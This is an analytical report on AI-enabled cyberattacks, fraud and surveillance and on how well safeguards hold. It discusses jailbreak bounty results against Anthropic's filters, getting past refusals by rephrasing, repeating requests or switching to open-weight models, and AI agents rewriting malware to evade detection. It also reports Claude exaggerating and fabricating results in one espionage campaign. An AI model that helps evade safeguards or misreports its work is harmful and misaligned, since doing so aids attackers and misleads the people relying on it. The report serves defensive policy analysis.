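The models that write phishing emails can also recognise them. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, how suspicious a set of emails was, it caught 97% of the 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. With only 18 legitimate emails in the test, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 15%. Like Herley's attacker, the defender is looking for something rare, so even a 1% rate would be a nuisance. If one email in 1,000 is phishing, the filter would raise about ten false alarms for each attack it caught.

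Attackers who send more messages are also easier to notice. Handmade spear phishing stays hidden partly because there is so little of it. Suppose that one recipient in 1,000 reports the email to a security company. An attacker who sends 340 emails has about a 29% chance of being reported at least once, while one who sends 34,000 can expect 34 reports. But a report is less useful when every message is different, because a filter can't catch the others by matching the text. Francia and colleagues also found that people who would not click on an email were less likely to report it if it contained more personal detail.

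The messages still share whatever the attacker doesn't create afresh each time, such as the sending addresses and the websites behind the links. The sender was the most common reason Heiding's participants gave for suspicion, and Claude often cited it too. Attackers can buy new domains for about $1 each, which adds roughly a cent per email if they send 100 from each one. Defenders can raise the cost of every message by blocking domains quickly.

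Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, asks what happens when a great many AI agents attack one well-protected organisation. Copies of a worm usually all fail or all succeed against a given target, because they all try the same thing. AI agents might each try something different. If the organisation has n defences, each of which fails with probability p, and there are N independent attempts, the chance L that at least one gets through is

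L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

If an attacker must get past ten defences that each fail 43% of the time, five attempts have about a 0.1% chance of succeeding. A million times as many attempts would make a break-in almost certain, but 17 more defences of the same quality would bring the chance back down to about 0.1%. Each added defence more than doubles the number of attempts the attacker needs, so the number of defences can grow much more slowly than the number of attempts.

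Lohn also considers attackers who learn from failure, so that a defence stays broken once they have beaten it. They need far fewer attempts, but each attempt may give them away. In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences. Each defence takes about 20 attempts to beat, and each attempt carries a 5% risk of detection. The chance that at least one attacker gets through all 15 unnoticed is under 5%. Doubling the attackers would raise that chance to about 9%, while doubling the defences would cut it to about two in 100 million.

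These results depend on the defences failing independently. If one stolen administrator password switches off five of them, those five count as one defence. The model also fits a company with a security team much better than a person with an email account, who may have only a password and a spam filter. With two defences that each fail 43% of the time, at least one of five independent attempts succeeds about 64% of the time.

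Lohn's formula gives the risk to one chosen target, but an opportunist doesn't need to breach any particular target. The organisation with ten defences is fairly safe from an attacker who makes five attempts on it. However, an attacker who makes one attempt on each of 100,000 organisations just like it can expect to get into about 22 of them.

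## What recorded misuse of AI models shows

AI makes it easier to research and deceive chosen victims, but we need records of actual misuse to know who is using it this way. Much of the evidence comes from AI developers, who can read what attackers ask their models to do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a large study of banned accounts and several sets of case studies. Security companies have published more case studies, some drawn from servers that attackers left open to the internet.

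### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts than this during the year, but the study included only those with enough detail to match the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. An account that Anthropic closed after one suspicious request would probably not qualify.

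Most of the attackers used Claude to prepare for attacks. About 67% of the accounts used it to help write malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move between computers inside a victim's network.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding scores for the attacker's profile, Claude's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or potential damage. Traditional risk formulas multiply such parts, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. The researchers added them because they wanted to notice someone who has built working malware but has not yet used it. The score ranks how concerning an account is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

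The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also point out that requests to build tools and write phishing messages became less common, while requests to look for user accounts inside a network became more common, which suggests that more attackers had already broken in. But investigators who get better at spotting activity inside networks will also find more of it. The share above a cut-off can also change a lot when scores change little, if many accounts are close to the cut-off. The study gives an average score for the year, 46.8, but not for each half.

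Technical skill was one component of the score, but differences in skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (r = 0.28). The number of techniques an attacker used was an equally poor predictor (r = 0.27). Whether the attacker used Claude to move around inside a network was a better predictor. The 54 accounts that did so had an average score of 56.4.

The sample may understate the link between skill and risk. Anthropic may notice unskilled users only when they try something alarming, but notice skilled users even when their requests are modest. If so, the sample has too few unskilled users with modest requests, which makes unskilled users as a group look riskier than they are.

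The study does not report how the attackers chose their victims. ATT&CK describes what attackers do, and a spy and a thief can use the same technique. Guru and colleagues note that ATT&CK does not yet cover automated target selection. For many accounts, the choice of victim may be impossible to determine, because someone can ask for malware without naming a victim or having chosen one. The study therefore can't show what share of AI misuse is opportunistic, and only individual cases offer evidence of how these attackers select victims.

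### Attackers who took what they found

In mid-2025 a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data and demand money to keep it private. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) calls the targeting opportunistic. Claude scanned thousands of internet-facing devices, and the criminal attacked organisations that had vulnerable ones.

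After breaking in, the criminal tailored the attack to the victim. Claude analysed the stolen financial records to decide how much to demand, usually between $75,000 and $500,000, and wrote ransom notes that cited the victim's figures. Anthropic published simulated versions of some of the files. One sets out several ways to profit from a single organisation, including blackmailing its biggest donors one by one. Another lists several companies as "abandoned targets" and a government financial institution as the main focus. If the simulations follow the originals closely, the criminal broke into many organisations and then concentrated on the most promising one, as many ransomware groups do. The simulated files don't show whether the abandoned companies had put up more resistance or just had less money.

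The FortiGate intruder is the clearest example of an attacker who gave up on victims that resisted. AWS could read the intruder's notes because they were stored unencrypted on a public server. The notes record repeated attempts that failed because software was up to date or a necessary connection was closed. The intruder concluded that one victim's key systems were "well-protected". But the intruder didn't always leave at the first obstacle, because AI made a second attempt easy enough to try before moving on. Once, the intruder gave an AI service a complete map of a victim's network, along with working passwords, and asked for a plan to get further.

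An opportunist can also harm organisations that have no weakness of their own. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attacks by suspected associates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that programmers had left inside. Another used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Those customers could have lost their data even with excellent security of their own, because the attacker exploited a weakness in their supplier's security.

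A campaign can concentrate on one country and still be opportunistic in its choice of victims. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers an investigation by TrendAI, a division of the security company Trend Micro. In October 2026 an attacker used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source hacking tool, to divide work among 44 AI agents. The agents tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan, and produced a report on each in the same format. TrendAI's researchers said AI has given attackers more workers, but "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". The attacker apparently preferred Japanese victims, since the agents also made fake login pages in Japanese, but nothing reported suggests that the attacker wanted any one of these organisations in particular.

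The attacks on Mexican government bodies are harder to classify as opportunistic or targeted. According to Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge*, the attacker used both Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT against several of them between December 2025 and February 2026. Trend Micro describes two similar campaigns in Latin America, one by Spanish speakers and one by Portuguese speakers, in which AI agents wrote new hacking tools as they went. An attacker who hits one Mexican agency after another may want that government's secrets, or may have found a weakness that its agencies share. Knowing what the attacker did when an agency's defences held would help distinguish these possibilities. Eventus Security says only that strong security settings can still stop such agents from getting further.

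It is also unclear who chose the victims of JadePuffer. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) calls it the first documented ransomware operation that a language model performed entirely by itself and dates it to July 2026, but does not discuss how the victims were chosen. In the hacking cases that Anthropic investigated up to August 2026, people were still heavily involved in selecting targets, even when AI agents did most of the other work.

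### Attackers who chose first

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, using Claude Code to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that people picked the targets and Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reading the results and approving the attack. Each additional target therefore required much less human time.

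Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, such as passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results. Anthropic does not report whether the group kept trying the organisations it had failed to breach. Anthropic banned the accounts over about ten days, which may have been too soon to tell.

A Russian espionage group that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known state hacking group, provides better evidence of persistence. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group targeted, many of them connected to the Ukrainian government or to military drones. When security products began to recognise the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. The group also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used guest information to find Ukrainian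 officials and drone makers. With AI doing much of the adapting, the group changed its tools and routes but kept pursuing the same kinds of people, a pattern criminologists call tactical displacement.

Targeted campaigns of this size no longer need a state behind them. In the spring of 2026, one French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The activist combined the stolen records with data from older breaches and built a dark web service where people could search by name for individuals connected to a political movement. Publishing private information about people so that others can find or harass them is called doxxing. The activist had targeted the movement, and many people were exposed only because they appeared in its files.

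| Attacker | Reason for choosing victims | Attempts | Known successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortionist, 2025 | Weak devices | Thousands of devices scanned | Possibly 17 or more organisations |
| FortiGate intruder, 2026 | Exposed page and weak password | Not reported | More than 600 devices |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Intelligence value | About 30 organisations | A handful |
| Russian espionage group, 2026 | Mostly links to Ukraine or drones | More than 20 organisations | At least 8 organisations |
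| French-speaking activist, 2026 | Politics | 42 organisations | At least 14 organisations |

We can't tell from these figures which kind of attacker succeeds more often, because a scanned device is not comparable to a foreign ministry that somebody attacked for a week. Success rates also matter less to an opportunist. The FortiGate intruder could fail on most devices and still have hundreds of victims. GTG-1002 was after particular targets, so it could break into five organisations and still miss the one it cared about most.

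### Attackers who could reach their goal through different victims

One Russian-speaking criminal came close to being a fixed-goal attacker. After attacking hotel-booking and financial technology companies, the criminal tried to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. According to Anthropic, the criminal found a method that worked on one AI company and repeated it against about 30 in roughly four days, with small changes for each. More than a dozen routes to the unreleased model failed. The criminal kept looking for others, but also stole access keys to existing models and used them for further attacks. Having something else to steal may have made it easier to keep going. It also makes this criminal a poor comparison for a terrorist who wants mass casualties.

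A Chinese operation that wanted informants on Uyghur units in the Syrian army could also choose whom to approach. It used Claude to search messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels for people who might be vulnerable because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. Claude then drafted messages in Syrian Arabic and translated the replies for an operator who did not speak the language. Claude refused some requests, including one for help with covert interrogation. The operation is a real example of AI helping an attacker judge who is a viable target, although Anthropic does not report whether anybody agreed to inform.

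None of these cases involves a confirmed attempt to cause mass casualties. The closest are five investigations into biological research, including work on bird flu and toxins, that could help either medicine or weapons. Anthropic says the people involved were working scientists and does not claim they intended harm. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody is trying, because such attackers are presumably rare and a competent one would have good reason to describe the work as medical research.

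### Fraud, surveillance and harassment

An app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which most of the people users could meet were AI personas. The studio advertised the service as fully human and charged users to keep chatting. Anthropic found that over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Victims selected themselves by using an app, much as people do when they answer an email about a Nigerian fortune. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks. At a minute each, typing them would take about 39,000 hours, or two weeks of full-time work for about 490 people. Herley expected correspondence to be the expensive part of a scam, and this studio had automated most of it.

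The studio still needed people to overcome users' suspicion, so it hired roughly one worker for every three AI personas to make video calls and follow users on social media. Its software also tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a machine. Anthropic does not say what happened to those users or how much money the studio made.

Governments have used AI to watch people who might once have seemed too unimportant to watch. Anthropic reports that a Chinese intelligence unit that monitors religious groups has shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its subjects ranged from Catholic cardinals to private citizens. In Iran, a security unit analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts. These cases fit the prediction that governments would single out more people once research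 took less work. But both governments watched ordinary citizens long before they had language models, so we can't tell how many of these people they would otherwise have left alone.

Someone who torments one person leaves much less evidence. The Ohio man who made sexual deepfakes of women he knew is the best-documented example in this report of a targeted attacker with little technical skill, and the details come from prosecutors. None of the Anthropic cases described above resembles his, but that is very weak evidence of how common such abuse is.

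### Who is missing from the record

Anthropic finds misuse through detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. These methods are more likely to find people who make many requests, ask for something recognisably dangerous or are already under suspicion. A man who asks for help with one friendly message to his former wife, hoping to learn where she now lives, looks like any other user. The 832-account study would also miss most harassment because it covers only violations of Anthropic's rules on cyber activity.

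The published cases are a further selection. Anthropic describes those in its 2026 report as the most "notable and novel" it had found and warns that they are not typical. A count of how many involve chosen victims would therefore reflect what Anthropic finds interesting more than how attackers in general behave. It would probably overstate the role of spies, whose operations are unusual and serious, and understate routine fraud.

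A developer also sees only what happens on its own models. The attacker in Mexico used models from two companies. The dating-app studio used models from several. Claude conducted the conversations, while the others edited pictures and suggested replies for the human workers. A company that saw only the pictures would have had little reason to suspect fraud. With open-weight models, the developer may see nothing. A consultant used Claude to design a mass surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system runs on local models, so Anthropic could not switch it off by banning the consultant.

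The number of accounts does not reliably indicate the number of attackers. Two linked Iranian surveillance units used a total of 16 Claude accounts. In another case, a reseller used a single account to pass on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. The French-speaking activist spent a month using access keys stolen from other people, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners.

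Bans can make this problem worse. After Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave biologists covert access to its models, the operator returned within days under new identities. An attacker who returns five times may appear in the data as six accounts, while one who gives up after the first ban appears once. Guru and colleagues use "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably and do not describe merging accounts that belonged to the same person. If they did not merge them, persistent attackers may be overrepresented among the 832, and part of the rise in risk could come from a few groups opening more accounts. Anthropic now sends some riskier security work through a verification scheme, which may change who appears in later counts.

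Cases from outside the AI companies have a different bias. AWS and TrendAI learned so much about the attackers because they had left their files on publicly accessible servers. More careful attackers would not have done this, so these cases probably make attackers who use AI look clumsier than they are.

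## What refusals and filters do to each attacker

Developers usually ban an account only after its owner has asked a model for something harmful. Model safeguards act earlier, when the request arrives or while the model is answering it. They stop some misuse, but often they only make it slower, less reliable and easier to notice. How much this matters to an attacker depends partly on whether one success is enough.

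### How safeguards work and what they cost a misuser

Trained refusals are part of the model itself, while a filter is a separate program that checks requests, answers or both. As the internet security engineer Eric Rescorla explains in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), neither is fully reliable, because people can phrase a request in countless ways and a model may respond differently to the same words each time. Developers also can't make a filter as strict as possible, because it would turn away more doctors, students and security staff.

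In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested several filters that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testers looked for jailbreaks (ways of wording requests that get past safeguards) and tried them on eight dangerous questions. In the table, a jailbreak counts as a serious failure if it worked on at least six of the eight and produced answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

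| Filter | Requests sent | Serious failures | Requests per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks requests and answers separately | 695,000 | 13 | About 53,000 |
| Checks each answer together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| Cheap filter first, then a more accurate one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | About 114,000 |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be chance, because it rests on only 15 failures. Even against the oldest design, finding a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions with at least half the normal detail took an average of 27 hours. Four jailbreaks did this. Only one did so against the second design, and finding it took 100 hours.

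No tester in the bounty programme got the third design to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. But experts outside the programme found jailbreaks that worked across the questions, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Anthropic then added a check on the model's internal activity. Nobody got full answers to all eight questions from this last version in more than 1,700 hours of testing, and it flagged only one in 2,000 ordinary requests.

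Getting past a filter can also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a difficult multiple-choice science exam, and it answered 74.2% of the questions correctly. When they put the questions through two kinds of jailbreak, its scores fell to 49% and 32.3%. Each question has four options, so the lower score is not much better than the 25% expected from guessing. But the two jailbreaks differed widely in how much they lowered the score, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find others that do less damage to the answers.

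A failed request may also draw attention. A paid tester can keep going after thousands of blocked requests, but a criminal who does the same gives the developer more reason to investigate the account with each one. The criminal faces this risk only if somebody reviews the blocked requests and acts on them.

### Many victims or many tries

Suppose an opportunist reaches 100,000 people and harms 0.1% of them, or 100 people. If a safeguard halves the success rate, the opportunist harms 50. Every reduction in the success rate reduces the harm in proportion.

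The reduction could be larger if the attacker needs a profit. At $136 for each success, the attack brings in 13.6 cents per person reached, or 6.8 cents once the safeguard has halved the success rate. An attacker who spends ten cents on each person would then lose money and give up. One who spends three cents, about what Czybik and colleagues paid for a tailored email, would still profit and might recover the lost income by reaching 200,000 people.

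Now suppose that a targeted attacker is after one person, has a 2% chance of success on each try, and can afford 200 tries. The chance that at least one try succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

where p is the chance per try and n is the number of tries. Halving p to 1% still leaves the attacker with an 87% chance. If 100 such attackers each pursued a different person, the safeguard would spare about 11 of the 98 people they would otherwise have harmed, whereas it spares half of the opportunist's victims.

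Limiting the attacker to 20 tries at 2% each lowers the chance of at least one success to 33%. Cutting the chance per try tenfold instead, to 0.2% over 200 tries, also gives 33%. Halving the chance per try has less effect because it is a smaller cut. When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on the product of n and p, so a defender should reduce whichever is easier to reduce.

The formula assumes that the tries are independent, meaning that knowing the outcome of one doesn't help predict the next. Often they aren't independent. If half of all targets have a defence that this attacker can never beat, and each try against the other half has a 4% chance of success, the average chance on a first try is still 2%, but 200 tries against the same target succeed only about half the time. The tries may also end early. The last column of the table assumes that each failed try carries a 5%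 risk that somebody stops the attacker for good.

| | Independent tries | Half of targets unbeatable | 5% risk of being stopped after each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tries at 2% | 98% | 50% | 29% |
| 200 tries at 1% | 87% | 49% | 17% |
| 20 tries at 2% | 33% | 28% | 22% |

In the middle column, the percentages on the left are averages over both kinds of target. Halving the chance of success per try barely lowers the attacker's overall chance there, because the attacker has more than enough tries to succeed against any vulnerable target. In the last column, the same halving cuts the overall chance by about two-fifths. A filter therefore helps much more against a persistent attacker when failures have consequences.

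The assumption is also wrong for attackers who learn from their failures, but in the other direction. Their later tries are better than their early ones, so a limit that ends the campaign early prevents the most dangerous tries.

### Requests and victims

Safeguards act on requests to a model, whereas these examples assume that they lower the chance of harming each victim. A scammer who sends everybody the same email needs a model to write it only once. If a filter independently blocks each request for the email with 90% probability, a scammer who makes 50 requests has a 99.5% chance of getting it. After that, the filter has no effect on how many of the 100,000 recipients fall for it.

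When an attacker needs the model again for each victim, a filter can reduce harm in proportion to the share of requests it blocks. The Chinese dating-app studio relied on Claude for its personas' messages, so blocking half of them would have badly disrupted the business. Tailored phishing also needs a new message for every recipient. Attackers who use AI to personalise attacks on a large scale therefore give the developer many more chances to stop them. But a single tailored email may look exactly like legitimate marketing, which makes it hard to detect.

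Finding a jailbreak is a fixed cost, like building an attack tool. At the average US wage, 27 hours of that work costs about $930, which is less than one cent per person if the attack reaches 100,000 people. An attacker with one victim bears the full $930 for that person. An intelligence service could easily afford this, but an abusive husband may have neither the skill nor the patience to find a jailbreak.

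He may not need a jailbreak, however, because a request for a friendly message contains nothing for a filter to catch. Trained refusals can also fail to stop people who don't reveal their purpose. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, tested the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, but never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks on software without stating a malicious purpose. Security professionals do this kind of work legitimately, so a model that always refused would be of little use to them.

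### Switching to a less guarded model

Someone who meets a refusal can try another model, as the Ohio man with more than 24 AI platforms could. In July 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, measured the cost of getting four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300. An attacker who can use any of the four gains nothing by attacking the best-guarded one, unless that model is much better at the task.

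Blocking street crime in one place usually moves only some of it elsewhere, but switching models takes much less effort than moving to another neighbourhood. How much a filter helps therefore depends on how good the attacker's alternative is. Suppose a filter cuts the targeted attacker's chance of success from 2% to 0.2% per try, over 200 independent tries. Without an alternative, the attacker's overall chance falls from 98% to 33%. If an unguarded model gives a 1.5% chance per try, the attacker switches and still has a 95% chance overall, so most of the filter's benefit disappears. If the unguarded model gives only 0.5%, the overall chance is 63%, and the filter keeps about half of its benefit.

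Open-weight models are the hardest alternative for a developer to close off. Anybody who runs one privately can leave out the filters, and Rescorla says that reversing the refusal training takes away little of current models' ability. Modified versions without refusals are already easy to find, though users don't always need one. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested recent open-weight models on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that one of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused. A few repeat attempts were enough to get past the refusals, as the formula for repeated tries would predict if a model's refusals are partly random.

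AISI estimates that the best open-weight models in its tests trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and on longer simulated attacks it matched a closed model almost seven months older. Barry estimates a lag of six to seven months for its successor, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026 the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon Ergo.

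A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when closed models are improving quickly. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Two publicly available closed models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored 38.1% and 40.7%. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also includes ExploitBench. Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports an overall score of 32.2% for Kimi K3, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

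On other tasks there is almost no gap. GLM-5.2 got 91.4% on the science exam that Cunningham and colleagues used, about the same as Opus 4.8 and a few points below GPT-5.5. Scores this close to the maximum can't distinguish the models well, but they suggest that somebody who needs answers to textbook questions loses little by switching. The same is probably true of somebody who wants a phishing email, since Czybik and colleagues wrote theirs with open-weight models.

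The filters on closed models should therefore matter most for the hardest tasks, and only until open-weight models catch up. AISI describes this interval as time for defenders to prepare. A software company can use it to find and fix flaws before opportunists have an unguarded model that finds them. The delay helps less against a patient attacker, because someone who has planned a massacre for years can wait another six months, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

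Price is not much of an obstacle. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Running a large model privately takes expensive hardware, but attackers can rent access to open-weight models from other companies. Those companies could add their own filters and monitoring, although an attacker would presumably look for one that doesn't.

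### Marginal risk and biological weapons

Marginal risk is the harm that a model adds beyond what people could do with textbooks, search engines, human helpers and other models. In the example above, an unguarded frontier model gives the targeted attacker a 98% chance of success, and an open-weight alternative gives 95%. The marginal risk is three percentage points, even though the attacker is very likely to succeed with either.

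Counting only the risk that a model adds avoids blaming it for information that is in every library, but the result depends on the baseline. Suppose that ten models are released in sequence, and each raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point over the best model before it. Each developer can truthfully say that its model added only one point, though together the models added ten. The same problem arises when several companies each justify weak safeguards by pointing to the others.

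For the fixed-goal attacker who wants to cause mass casualties, Rescorla asks whether a lack of knowledge holds the attacker back and, if so, how much of the missing knowledge a model can supply. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case where knowledge isn't the main obstacle. In one experiment, two physicists designed a plausible bomb from published literature, but getting the nuclear material is much harder. Many of the materials for chemical and biological weapons are easier to get, but the laboratory work is difficult and sometimes dangerous to the attacker. A model's advice could help more there, and Rescorla cites evidence that some models answer questions about laboratory technique better than experts.

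The quality of the answers matters more to this attacker than to most. An intruder who asks for a program can run it and see within minutes whether it works, but somebody growing a pathogen may not discover a mistake for weeks. If a project needs eight correct answers and the attacker can't check any of them, all eight would be right about 9% of the time at the 74.2% accuracy that Claude Opus 4 achieved without a jailbreak, and about 0.3% of the time at 49% accuracy. Exam scores won't carry over directly to laboratory work on weapons, and an attacker with some training would catch some of the errors, but the example shows how a moderate loss of accuracy can ruin a long project.

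It also helps the defender that a fixed-goal attacker may get only a few attempts at making a biological weapon, because each one takes time, money and materials. In an invented example, an attacker who makes three independent attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, has a 5.9% chance of succeeding at least once. Halving the chance per attempt lowers that to 3.0%. If a success would kill 100,000 people, the reduction prevents about 2,900 deaths on average per attacker. A safeguard that barely affects a stalker who can easily try 200 times could therefore be very valuable against a would-be mass murderer who can try only three times.

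This benefit also depends on which other models are available. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. The test did not measure whether the answers were correct, so it shows that an attacker can get a response elsewhere but not that the response would help. AISI's estimate of the lag does not settle this because it covers only hacking, and AISI warns against applying it to other abilities. If open-weight models are nearly as good as closed models at laboratory advice, filters on closed models will add little protection against anyone who knows how to switch.

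### Can safeguards stop a determined attacker?

Rescorla concludes that it is "not practical to prevent model misuse by sophisticated users". Guardrails on hosted models, which a company runs for its customers, are "modestly effective" in an arms race with people trying to get around them. But skilled or well-funded attackers can switch to open-weight models. Rescorla argues that, at best, guardrails force these attackers to arrange their own computing and accept slightly worse results than frontier models would give. Rescorla therefore argues that governments should concentrate on what happens after the misuse. For biological and other mass-casualty weapons, this means restricting dangerous materials, watching for attempts to buy them, and checking orders to synthesise dangerous substances.

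Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts more weight on what developers do, though he was not answering Rescorla. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether somebody can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. The risk can never be zero, but he thinks the right choices can make it very small.

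The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Rescorla is discussing whether safeguards can prevent misuse by capable people, while the developers argue that safeguards can reduce harm even when some people get through. A filter that takes 100 hours to beat, spoils many of the answers and forces attackers to send thousands of suspicious requests reduces harm if some of them give up or get caught. Rescorla accepts a version of this argument for sexual deepfakes, and expects that restrictions on mainstream platforms could greatly reduce their number. But Rescorla also cites research that found that when Mr. Deepfakes, a website for such material, closed, activity moved to other sites without falling overall.

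Past behaviour gives the developers some support. The FortiGate intruder and GTG-1002 both used commercial models although open-weight ones were available. They may have stayed because the commercial models were better, or because the safeguards hindered them little. In the second case, stronger safeguards might drive such attackers to open-weight models, where the developer would no longer see what they were doing.

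Amodei's argument is weaker when applied to the whole industry. A developer can make its own model very hard to misuse, but it can't control the safeguards on a competitor's model or on an open-weight one. How much its own safeguards still help then depends on how much worse the attacker's next-best model is. For hacking, the July results for Kimi K3 suggest that "slightly behind" understated the gap at the time, at least on the hardest tasks. For fake images and phishing emails, Rescorla's conclusion looks right, because the alternatives are already good enough.

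Targeted attackers also vary in sophistication. Under Rescorla's argument, guardrails could stop a jealous ex-partner with no technical ability if the request is recognisably harmful and no easy alternative exists. By the same argument, they are least likely to stop well-funded spies, who have the skill to switch models and the patience to keep trying.

Filters that work on today's models may be too weak for the next ones, because the same failure does more damage when the model is more capable. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.

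## Controlling access, watching accounts and protecting victims

A developer whose filters are not yet good enough can still decide who can use a model. Developers have gone furthest with this in computer security, where a request can be harmless or criminal depending on who makes it. For example, a tester hired by a bank to break into its network needs the same software as a thief who wants to rob it.

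### Checking who is asking

Anthropic relaxes the safeguards on its strongest models for approved security professionals. Individual applicants must have a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while companies also give their legal name, address and registration number. *Cyber Verification Program* describes the scheme's three tiers, which date from October 2026.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
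|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 | None |

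OpenAI has a similar scheme called Daybreak. Its Blue tier is for general defensive work and its Red tier is for advanced testing. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and OpenAI warns that signing a contract does not guarantee access to either tier.

The difference between the tiers is large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed a set of advanced hacking requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5%. Blue users get that model without its filters, but it still completed only 2.0%, because its training made it refuse the rest. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red users can get, completed 95.0%. Blue access would therefore give both impostors and honest testers almost no extra help with requests like these.

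An identity check deters opportunists mainly by taking away their anonymity, and many will prefer a model that doesn't require one. An abusive husband can pass the check with his own passport, but he doesn't need a special tier, because an ordinary chatbot will write a friendly message for him. The check might still help the police find him later.

Spies can apply through a genuine company with real employees, like i-Soon. According to an earlier October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic addresses this risk by considering whether somebody could force an applicant to hand over its access, and by being more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. This caution can also exclude honest testers because of the country they work in.

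Vetting an organisation does not mean that everyone who can reach its systems has been vetted. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that an unauthorised group was using Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where to find the model partly from leaked information. The group had reportedly not used the model for attacks.

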